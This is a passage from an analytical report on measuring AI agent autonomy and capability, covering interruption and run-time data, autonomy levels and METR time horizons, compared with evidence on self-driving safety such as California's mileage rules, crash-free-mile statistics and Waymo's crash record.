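In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) accept that the trend in disengagements is useful for planning, but reject it as a basis for safety claims. The rate may fall because the car has improved, because the drivers have come to trust it, or because the developer has moved it to quieter streets.

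The main defence of these counts is that crashes are too rare for developers to learn much from them quickly, while takeovers are common and some are near misses. A takeover half a second before a collision does reveal something about the car, but to use it, the developer has to estimate what would have happened without the takeover, perhaps by replaying the recorded scene in a simulation. Suppose the replays showed that one of the cautious driver's 10 takeovers prevented a crash, and so did one of the relaxed driver's two. Both cars would then have one averted crash in 10,000 miles, instead of a fivefold difference in takeovers. This defence therefore supports studying individual takeovers more than it supports publishing their rate.

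Since California changed its rules in April 2026, companies must report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, and give more information about collisions and miles travelled, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The announcement doesn't mention disengagements. A car that gets stuck at a junction is a clearer sign of trouble than a safety driver taking over, because it doesn't depend on how nervous the driver is and can happen when nobody is in the driver's seat. Hard braking is more ambiguous, since the car may have misjudged a gap or a child may have run into the road.

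The rules that set mileage thresholds for permits also introduce standards for remote drivers and remote assistants. A remote driver controls the car from elsewhere, while a remote assistant only advises it, for example on how to get round a blocked lane. The car keeps driving itself when it receives advice, so no disengagement occurs. A fleet could therefore have very few disengagements while remote assistants resolve its hardest situations. To support a claim of independence, its operator would also need to report how often the cars received advice.

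Interventions in office work are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, over the previous six months, more than half of its agents' successes on tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one intervention. If 70 of 100 such tasks succeeded, fewer than 35 succeeded without intervention. Some of the other successful tasks might have succeeded anyway, and OpenAI doesn't say what it counted as an intervention.

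People interrupt agents for many reasons. Anthropic had its Claude model classify interruptions in Claude Code. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. In 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. A user who changes the requirements would have to interrupt a human engineer too.

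### How long an agent runs unattended

Anthropic also measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026 and has since fallen somewhat.

Anthropic calls run time an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A faster agent finishes the same work in less time, and users who attempt bigger projects increase run time. A stuck agent can also run for a long time. Run time rose smoothly across new model releases, whereas improvements in the models alone should have produced jumps. Anthropic suspects that users' growing trust was part of the cause, much as a safety driver's trust can raise the miles per disengagement.

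Two other measures, approvals and interruptions, lead to opposite conclusions about whether Claude Code becomes more independent as users gain experience. New users let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 past sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble.

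Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It bases this partly on a comparison of the longest runs, about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The comparison is weak support because, as Anthropic acknowledges, METR's figure measures how long the tasks would take a person, not how long the agent runs. A user with real code at stake may also have good reason not to rely on an agent that fails half the time.

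Anthropic's internal records are better evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded, and the staff may have learned to give it clearer instructions.

### Levels of autonomy

Instead of counting events, Feng and colleagues classify agents by the role that the user plays. Such scales are an old idea. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale for controlling undersea machines, and the car industry has its own levels of driving automation. For the software company's agent, the five levels would look like this:

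| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The engineer plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The engineer and the agent share the planning and the work, and the engineer can take over. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences. The engineer can request changes. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the engineer only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs approval for an important action. |
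| 5 | Observer | The engineer can read the logs and switch the agent off, but has no other control. |

The level names can mislead because other scales use them differently. In an older scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares with this one, the "consultant" is the AI system, and it acts only when a person calls on it. The levels also don't measure competence, so the company's good overnight agent and the one that gets half its fixes wrong are both at Level 5.

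Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would cap the level at which an agent may operate, so an assessor would need a way to find an agent's level. They suggest an "assisted evaluation" to find the least help an agent needs to reach a chosen score. The agent first attempts the tasks alone. If it falls short, a standby user gives only approvals and other Level 4 help in the next round, then advice, and so on until it passes.

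An agent's level depends on the chosen pass mark. Suppose the maintenance agent fixes 80 of 100 bugs alone, 88 when an engineer deals with approvals and passwords, and 96 when she also gives advice. The agent is at Level 5 if the pass mark is 80, Level 4 if it is 85, and Level 3 if it is 95. Its level also depends on the engineer, because a more skilled one might get the agent to 96 with fewer consultations.

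The proposal also partly conflicts with the definition behind it. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, but an assisted evaluation assigns the level according to how well the agent performs with a given amount of help. Measuring how much help an agent needs is still useful for the company's decision. If the company reports all three scores with the help given in each round, a manager can see what the agent does alone and how much an engineer's time would add.

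## Distance driven as a measure of driving competence

Makers of self-driving vehicles also withdraw human help in stages. In California, a company first tests with a safety driver at the wheel, then with the driver's seat empty, and then applies to run a commercial service. Under rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, the company must drive a minimum distance in each testing phase before it can move on.

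### California's mileage rules

According to the California DMV's announcement, a light vehicle must cover 50,000 miles in each testing phase, and a vehicle of 10,001 pounds or more must cover 500,000. The law firm Covington adds the phases together to get totals of 100,000 and 1,000,000 miles before commercial deployment. At least 200,000 of the heavy vehicle's miles must be driven in California, which had banned testing of such vehicles.

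California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the conditions for the first phase. The vehicle must drive the miles in autonomous mode on public roads "throughout the operational design domain", which means the roads, speeds, weather and hours that its system is designed for. A company that wants to drive downtown at night therefore can't do all its testing in the suburbs at noon. But for light vehicles the clause sets no minimum for each part of the domain, so most of the 50,000 miles could be easy ones.

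The mileage clause doesn't require crash-free miles. The company must submit its collision reports, system failures and hard-braking events from the previous year, and the DMV can refuse a permit if it finds an unreasonable risk. Covington notes that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk". A car that crashed three times in 50,000 miles would meet the distance requirement, and the DMV would have to judge how much the crashes mattered.

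Distance alone is also not enough. Every applicant must submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. Covington counts 14 areas that the safety case must cover, including cybersecurity and remote assistance. Federal regulators have only encouraged companies to publish their own safety assessments, and don't approve them.

A company with a driverless testing permit needs further approval for any of seven changes: a different level of automation, a new type of road, a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher, a new area, different days or hours, the removal of a restriction, or a new make or model of vehicle. Software updates aren't on the list. To apply for approval, the company must have driven 25,000 test miles with a safety driver in a light vehicle, or 250,000 in a heavy one. Covington reads this as requiring additional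 miles.

The rules may have to change, as Teamsters California, a union body, sued the DMV over them in August 2026. Its main claim, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California regulators rushed their decision on driverless trucks, Teamsters' lawsuit says* (2026), is that the DMV skipped an economic study that state law requires for any rule with an impact above $50 million in a year. The DMV had put the cost at $5.8 million, while the union estimates direct costs of almost $288 million in the first year (Riquelmy, *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks*). The DMV declined to comment, but William Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told the Los Angeles Times that the rules had gone through more than a year of proposals, hearings and revisions.

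The union wants the court to set aside all the amendments, including those for light vehicles. But its main claim is about procedure, so a ruling on that claim wouldn't settle whether 500,000 miles is enough evidence that a truck can drive safely.

### What crash-free miles prove

Suppose a car drives *n* miles without a crash. If crashes occur independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the chance of no crashes in *n* miles is about e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5% when *rn* = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3. A crash rate above about 3/*n* would therefore give a crash-free record less than a 5% chance, so the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is about 3/*n*.

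The same formula works for any event, including deaths. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) miles, or about 275 million, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, reached this figure with an equivalent formula and calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

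Crashes are much more common than deaths, so the distances are shorter. For human drivers, Kalra and Paddock used 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, and an estimate of 382 once unreported crashes are included. California's distances give these upper bounds if no crash occurs:

| Crash-free miles | Upper bound on crashes per 100 million miles | Compared with the human rate of 382 |
|---|---|---|
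| 50,000 (light vehicle, one phase) | 6,000 | 16 times |
| 100,000 (light vehicle, both phases) | 3,000 | 8 times |
| 500,000 (heavy vehicle, one phase) | 600 | 1.6 times |
| 1,000,000 (heavy vehicle, both phases) | 300 | 0.8 times |

Driving 50,000 miles without a crash doesn't rule out a crash rate 16 times the human rate, but it isn't evidence that the car crashes that often. A car with five times the human crash rate would have about a 38% chance of covering that distance without a crash. The figures for heavy vehicles are rougher, because the human rate covers all motor vehicles, not just trucks. Adding the two phases together also mixes miles in which a safety driver could prevent a crash with miles in which nobody in the vehicle could.

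California did not require the miles to be crash-free. Such a requirement would have rejected most trucks that drive as well as people, because a truck exactly as safe as the average human driver would have only a 15% chance of driving 500,000 miles without a crash of any kind. It would also have done almost nothing to rule out a high death rate, since a truck 100 times as deadly as the average human-driven vehicle would have a 58% chance of finishing the distance without killing anyone.

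Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet that does have failures would have to drive to measure its failure rate to within 20%, and how far to show that its rate was 20% lower than the human rate. The times in brackets are for the same fleet of 100 cars.

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
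| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Measuring a death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, because (1.96 / 0.2)² is about 96, and at the human rate that many deaths occur over 8.8 billion miles. A safer fleet would have to drive even further for its death rate to be measured as precisely.

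For the last comparison, the paper gives both 5 billion and 11 billion miles. A fleet that is in fact 20% safer would have an even chance of producing a statistically significant result after 5 billion miles and an 80% chance after 11 billion. Smaller improvements take far more driving to detect, and a fleet that is only 5% safer would need 215 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". This is true of deaths if the evidence must be gathered before the cars enter service. It is less true of crashes, because a large fleet can drive a few million miles fairly quickly. But 50,000 miles is only about a thirtieth of the shortest distance the table gives for reported crashes.

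### Which miles, and whose

Some miles are much riskier than others, but the 3/*n* formula counts them all equally. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that human drivers in the areas where its cars drive have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. If these rates are a fair guide to difficulty, 50,000 miles in Phoenix are about as demanding as 14,500 in San Francisco.

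Suppose a car crosses the United States, about 2,800 miles, without anyone touching the wheel and without crashing. This is a real achievement and proves that the system can make such a trip, but it is very weak evidence about the crash rate. The upper bound on that rate is about 107,000 crashes per 100 million miles, or 280 times the human rate. A car that crashed 20 times as often as people do would have about an 81% chance of making the crossing without a crash.

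The route further weakens the evidence. Most of the miles would be on freeways, with traffic moving in one direction and almost nobody on foot. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 93 with pedestrians over the distance that Waymo's cars have covered on city streets. These are almost half of all the injury crashes expected, and few of the situations that lead to them occur on freeways. Many of the 2,800 miles are also driven in similar weather, and all of them are driven by one car with one version of its software.

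People are also more likely to publicise successful drives. If a car has a 20% chance of crossing the country without an intervention, ten attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one clean crossing. To judge the car's competence from a successful drive, readers also need to know how the other nine attempts went.

Riquelmy reports that the Teamsters' complaint cites a 1,000-mile driverless run by Aurora Innovation, a developer of self-driving trucks. Even if nothing went wrong, the upper bound on the trucks' crash rate after 1,000 miles would be almost 800 times the human rate, so the run is better evidence that Aurora can operate a truck over that distance than that its trucks are safe.

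The car's driving software may also change during the 50,000 miles. If a company replaced it four times at equal intervals during the test, the final version would have driven only 10,000 miles. Taken alone, those miles would put an upper bound of 30,000 per 100 million miles on its crash rate.

Resetting the mileage count after every update would be too strict, since most updates leave most of the system unchanged. But an update that makes a car better at merging could also make it worse at noticing cyclists, and this couldn't be detected from miles driven before the update. California requires companies to identify the software version in each test vehicle, but a new version doesn't by itself count as one of the seven changes. A company may therefore be able to rewrite its driving software without meeting the 25,000-mile condition, which it must meet to extend its operating hours by even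 an hour. Its safety case should still cover the new version.

### What other evidence can add

A defender of California's rules could answer that 50,000 miles is a minimum meant to expose serious faults before a car drives with nobody in the driver's seat, not proof that the car is safe. The requirement does this reasonably well. A car that crashed once every 5,000 miles on average would almost certainly crash during the test, probably about ten times, and the DMV would have a report of each collision. On this view, the safety case has to provide most of the evidence, and the test miles are a check on it under real road conditions.

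This is a good defence of a minimum distance, but it means a company can't cite the 50,000 miles as proof that its car drives as well as a person. It also makes the permit depend on how well the DMV can judge a safety case.

#### Combining miles with prior evidence

Bayesian methods can combine road miles with other evidence in one calculation. The assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the car's possible crash rates, based on evidence from before the road test, such as simulation results. The assessor then raises or lowers those probabilities based on the road miles.

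Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car is good, meaning that it averages 200 crashes per 100 million miles, and sees a 10% chance that it is bad, meaning that it averages 2,000. A good car has a 90% chance of driving 50,000 miles without a crash, and a bad one has a 37% chance. If the car does drive that far without a crash, the assessor's confidence that it is good should rise to 0.9 × 0.905 / (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.368), or about 96%. After 500,000 miles without a crash, that confidence would exceed 99.99%.

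When the same method is applied to deaths, test miles provide almost no evidence. If the good vehicle causes 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles and the bad one causes 5, then 500,000 miles without a death raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to only 90.2%.

Prior evidence can also be expressed as a distance. For one simple family of priors, in which higher rates are steadily less likely, the upper bound becomes 3 / (*b* + *n*), where *n* is the number of failure-free test miles and *b* is the number of failure-free miles the prior evidence is equivalent to. Lowering the bound on crashes to the human rate of 382 per 100 million miles takes about 785,000 miles in total, so a light vehicle with 50,000 failure-free test miles would need prior evidence equivalent to another 735,000. A truck with 500,000 failure-free test miles would need prior evidence equivalent to about 274.5 million miles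 to match the human death rate.

The result therefore depends mainly on whether the prior is justified. An enthusiastic developer could choose one that makes the car look safe before it has been driven. Zhao and colleagues, who rejected disengagement trends as a basis for safety claims, propose a more cautious method. The assessor commits only to a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the car meets its target, and uses the least favourable prior consistent with it. In the crash example, a pessimist might set the bad car's rate at 400 instead of 2,000, because a clean record does less to rule out a car that is only slightly too dangerous. The 50,000 miles would raise confidence from 90% to only 91%.

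#### Testing chosen scenarios

In scenario tests, testers expose a car to particular hazards instead of waiting for them to occur. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once in every 100,000 miles. A 50,000-mile test would have about a 39% chance of including at least one such case, but a tester can stage 1,000 of them in simulation or on a track. If the car avoids the child in 990 of them, this hazard should cause about one crash in every 10 million miles.

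That estimate relies on the simulated child behaving like a real one, and on the hazard being as common as the tester thinks. Road miles can help check both assumptions. Using scenario tests and road miles together is therefore better than using either alone, and California requires some of each. Before a company tests on public roads, it must test under controlled conditions that simulate the intended domain as closely as practicable.

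Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles on roads to measure how its cars affect deaths, so it has used scenarios to study them. It reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This result makes it more plausible that Waymo's cars would prevent deaths. But a set of crashes caused by people can't include new kinds of crash that only software would cause. Kalra and Paddock give cyberattacks as one example.

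### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, more than 5,000 times California's 50,000-mile minimum. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |
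| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |

These counts include crashes that were somebody else's fault. In the first row, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes over the same distance, and Waymo had about 3. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction is at least about 85%.

#### How Waymo matches the miles

A fair comparison needs human miles that resemble Waymo's. The company takes human drivers' crashes from police records and their mileage from state traffic data for the counties where it operates, and it includes only passenger vehicles on surface streets. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. This accounts for much of the difference between San Francisco and Phoenix, and between busy and quiet districts within a city. Crash rates are generally higher late at night,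 but the comparison doesn't adjust for time of day because the traffic data are annual averages.

People also fail to report many crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. Without this correction, the human rate would fall to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes its advantage there look smaller than it is.

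When Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, it counts the vehicles involved in crashes for both. Counting crashes for humans but vehicles for Waymo would make Waymo look worse than it is. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A Waymo car that also crashed once in 100 miles would then seem twice as bad as the human drivers.

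Waymo produced the comparison and has an interest in the result. The comparison is still more credible than an ordinary company claim because the crash reports go to federal regulators, anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation, and peer-reviewed papers describe the methods. The reductions are also too large for modest errors in matching to explain.

#### What the comparison leaves out

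The human drivers in the comparison include drunk, distracted and tired ones, and people in old cars. The comparison therefore shows that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driving on those streets, but not that they are safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car. Waymo explains that nobody has good data on how far sober drivers travel. It cites a study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re, still in peer review, that included a comparison with newer cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than those cars. That comparison accounts for the age of the cars but still includes drunk drivers.

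The record also covers only certain roads. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo excludes freeways from the comparison because it has too few miles on them, and its current cities get little snow. The 271.3 million miles are strong evidence about driving on surface streets in those cities, but much weaker evidence about driving in a snowy city or driving a loaded truck at 65 miles per hour.

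Other failures don't appear in crash statistics. Peter Finn, a co-chair of Teamsters California, told the Los Angeles Times about autonomous vehicles that had blocked first responders, and about a 2025 blackout in San Francisco that left Waymo taxis stuck in the road. The union has an interest in protecting jobs, but the point is sound. Waymo responds that its figures include any crash in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo car, but a car that delays an ambulance without causing a crash still adds crash-free miles to the total. California's new requirement to report immobilised vehicles should make some of these cases easier to count.

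Waymo's cars also drove these miles with access to remote human assistants, which the company calls part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. The crash record is therefore evidence only about the cars with that support.

Finally, the total mileage combines many software versions. Waymo argues that pooling is normal in vehicle safety research, that recent miles make up a growing share, and that dividing the data would leave too few crashes to analyse. These are good reasons to pool the data for measuring how the service has affected safety so far. But they don't show that the next release will be as safe, and Waymo relies on separate tests and a safety case to approve each release.

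#### Deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it hasn't driven far enough in the areas where it operates for a statistically significant result. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human driving would have led to about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been involved in none, the 3/*n* formula would put the upper bound on their rate at 1.10 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate. With one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to show that its rate was no higher than the human one. The national rate is only a rough standard, since it includes freeways, trucks and motorcycles.

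The 95% reduction in crashes with serious injury or death is encouraging, because deaths often fall when serious crashes do, but it doesn't establish that Waymo's death rate is lower than that of human drivers. If all three of Waymo's crashes in that category had killed one person each, the reduction would still be 95%, but the death rate would be about the same as the national rate for human drivers. Nothing in Waymo's figures suggests that this happened.

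Waymo could collect this much evidence only because regulators had already let its cars drive without anyone at the wheel. A new company applying for its first driverless permit has no such record, and it can't use Waymo's, because a different system drove those miles.

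## Human working time as a measure of what agents can do

Software maintenance can't be measured in miles, as a taxi fleet's work can. An agent may correct a spelling mistake in one task and trace a fault through a hundred files in the next, and a count of tasks would treat the two as equal. METR puts such tasks on one scale by how long each would take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon.

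### How METR calculates a time horizon

The calculation has five steps:

1. METR collects tasks that a program can grade. The suite it used in early 2026 had about 230, in about 80 families of similar tasks, and they ranged from one second of human work to more than 20 hours. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.
2. Skilled contractors attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If nobody has produced a usable time, a researcher estimates one.
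3. The model, in a scaffold, attempts each task several times, and the grader marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.
4. A program fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
5. METR reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic function, which falls from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones:

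*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half whatever the slope. The program finds the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives each task in a large family less weight, so twenty similar tasks can't dominate the result.

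### From 50% to 99%

On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes (289 minutes). Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two figures determine the curve. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and under the formula the odds are (*h*/*t*)^*β*, so 4 = (289/27)^*β* and *β* = ln 4 / ln(289/27), or about 0.585. At this slope, each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third.

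Rearranging the formula gives the task length for any success rate *p*: *t* = *h* × ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^(1/*β*). For 99%, that is 289 × (1/99)^(1/0.585), or about 0.11 minutes.

| Success rate | Task length for Claude Opus 4.5, in human working time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

Only the first two rows are METR's estimates. The others extend the curve, and the last one is unreliable. METR holds that its data can't support a 99% horizon at all. It would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, which is more than its whole suite contains. (By the 3/*n* formula, 300 successes without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at 1%.) METR would also need far fewer than 1% of the tasks to be faulty. If a bug in the grader made 2% of them impossible, even a perfect agent would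 score 98%, and METR would have to put every model's 99% horizon at zero.

Another problem is that the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results on short tasks affect the estimate for long ones, and vice versa. METR demonstrated this with a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, by counting all its failures on tasks under 15 minutes as passes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which lowered the 80% horizon and raised the 50% horizon.

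Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, objects that a 50% standard doesn't address reliable performance at all. His *Misplaced panic over AI progress* notes that models still have plenty of room to improve on METR's tasks if the standard is 80% or 95%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends, so horizons at higher reliability probably do too. That may be true of growth rates, but a company deciding whether to leave an agent alone needs to know how long the horizon is at high reliability, and similar trends don't establish that. Opus 4.5 also doesn't fit the pattern well. It set a record at 50%, while its 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models, though the two-number curve may be partly responsible.

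### What the hours don't mean

A horizon of nearly five hours refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long an agent can work. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, describes METR as a group that tests how long AI systems can autonomously handle difficult tasks, which could suggest that the hours are the agent's. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a five-hour task within an hour.

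The mistake is easy to make because the distinction hardly matters for human workers. Someone who can do a five-hour job can work for five hours. Newspaper headlines about tasks "lasting" five hours also omit that this is how long the tasks take a human.

A company also cannot add up small jobs to get a long one. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could do them in parallel. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

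An agent can often fail at tasks shorter than its horizon, so a company can't safely hand over all of them. The fitted curve gives Opus 4.5 only about a 71% chance of success on a one-hour task. If the software company gave the model 100 one-hour bugs overnight, it should expect about 29 failures, even if its bugs were just like METR's tasks. That could be acceptable if an engineer can spot a bad fix in a minute. METR points out that other work, where mistakes are serious or hard to detect, is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

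An agent with a 50% success rate can also pass some tasks every time and fail others every time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would therefore help with some failures but not with many others. A company that knew which tasks the agent reliably passes could delegate them with some confidence, but the horizon doesn't identify them.

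### Does human time track difficulty for agents?

There is good evidence that, on METR's own tasks, the time experts need predicts whether a model will succeed. METR reported a strong relationship between the two when it announced the measure. It suggested that agents struggle more to string together long sequences of actions than with the skills needed for any single step. If so, longer tasks are harder because they give an agent more chances to go wrong.

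In OpenAI's records of its own research work, agents also succeeded less often on longer tasks, but success varied much more with the kind of work. In October 2026 OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Agents working alone succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Some of this gap may exist because the coding tasks were longer. Still, a manager who knew only how long a task would take a person would lack important information about whether an agent could do it.

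The gap is wider between fields. METR found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. If that gap applied to Opus 4.5, its horizon would fall from 289 minutes to between three and seven. A person who can fix a difficult bug can nearly always fill in a web form, so employers don't usually test for both, but they would have to with an agent.

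Even within software, human time may not always predict an agent's success. METR reports that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success on SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's set of paid freelance programming jobs. More expensive jobs should generally take more hours, so agents should fail them more often, and the METR researcher who describes the result can't explain it. Clients may pay for urgency or unusual skills as much as for hours, which would make price a poor measure of working time. Or success on these jobs may not depend on how long they take. Timing programmers on the jobs would help to decide between these explanations.

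#### Whose hours?

The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR's contractors are skilled, with about five years of relevant experience on average, but they are new to the project. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that a specialist can be up to ten times as fast as a newcomer. At the top of that range, a 289-minute task would take the company's own engineer about half an hour.

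Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is even wider. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Time horizons projected in the style of METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer. The comparison is imperfect because he adjusted OpenAI's figure himself and because the projections are extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, not measured by METR. They may be wrong even if METR's measurements are right.

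Nathan Witkin, another critic, calls the contractors a very small and biased sample of the researchers' peers in *Against the METR graph*. METR accepts that different people would give different times, and expects top engineers at AI companies to be faster than its contractors. Using their times would shorten the task estimates and lower every horizon. But METR also discards most of the information in failed attempts. If a contractor gives up after six hours, the task probably takes longer than that, so counting such attempts would lengthen the estimates. The size of the combined error is unclear.

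#### Tidy tasks

Witkin's other main complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic, and METR largely concedes it. A program must be able to grade each task, so the instructions must be precise and the result must be in a fixed form. None of the original tasks required working with another agent, and few involved severe consequences for a mistake. By contrast, a customer reporting a real bug to the company might write that the invoice page "looks odd" when the engineer who wrote the page is on holiday and a bad fix could send out a thousand wrong bills.

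Because of these differences, horizons probably overstate the length of real tasks that agents can complete. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests graded it. AI companies can also train models directly on any kind of task that a program can grade. To avoid overestimating models, METR would have to build gradable tasks that are more realistic than the ones companies train on, which it considers hard. METR also mostly writes tasks it thinks models may manage in a year or two, so the suite may lack tasks that look hopeless for them.

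### How exact is one agent's figure?

For Opus 4.5, the estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes had a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Most of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised the suite in January, the number of tasks of eight hours or longer rose from 14 to still only 31. Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

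The human times are noisy too, particularly for the long tasks, where researchers more often had to guess. METR estimates that 80% of individual contractors' times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. Because overestimated tasks are more likely to end up at the top of the range, the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR recorded. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the figure.

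In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program, which had penalised steep slopes and so made every curve a little too shallow. Like the failures on easy tasks, this raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered 80% horizons generally. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The figures for Opus 4.5 in the table above predate the correction, so its true slope was probably somewhat steeper than 0.585.

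A handful of tasks can change the estimate more than that mistake did. About 15% of the tasks are public, and when METR left them out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on the public tasks. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at a few of them that involve improving a program's or model's performance. Leaving out the public tasks and adjusting for noisy times would lower the estimate to about 5 hours 20 minutes.

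As METR stresses, reasonable changes to the analysis generally produce estimates within its published intervals, but most of the changes it tried lower the 50% horizons of recent models. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, even as a measure of the model's performance on tasks like METR's.

### Longer tasks and other measures

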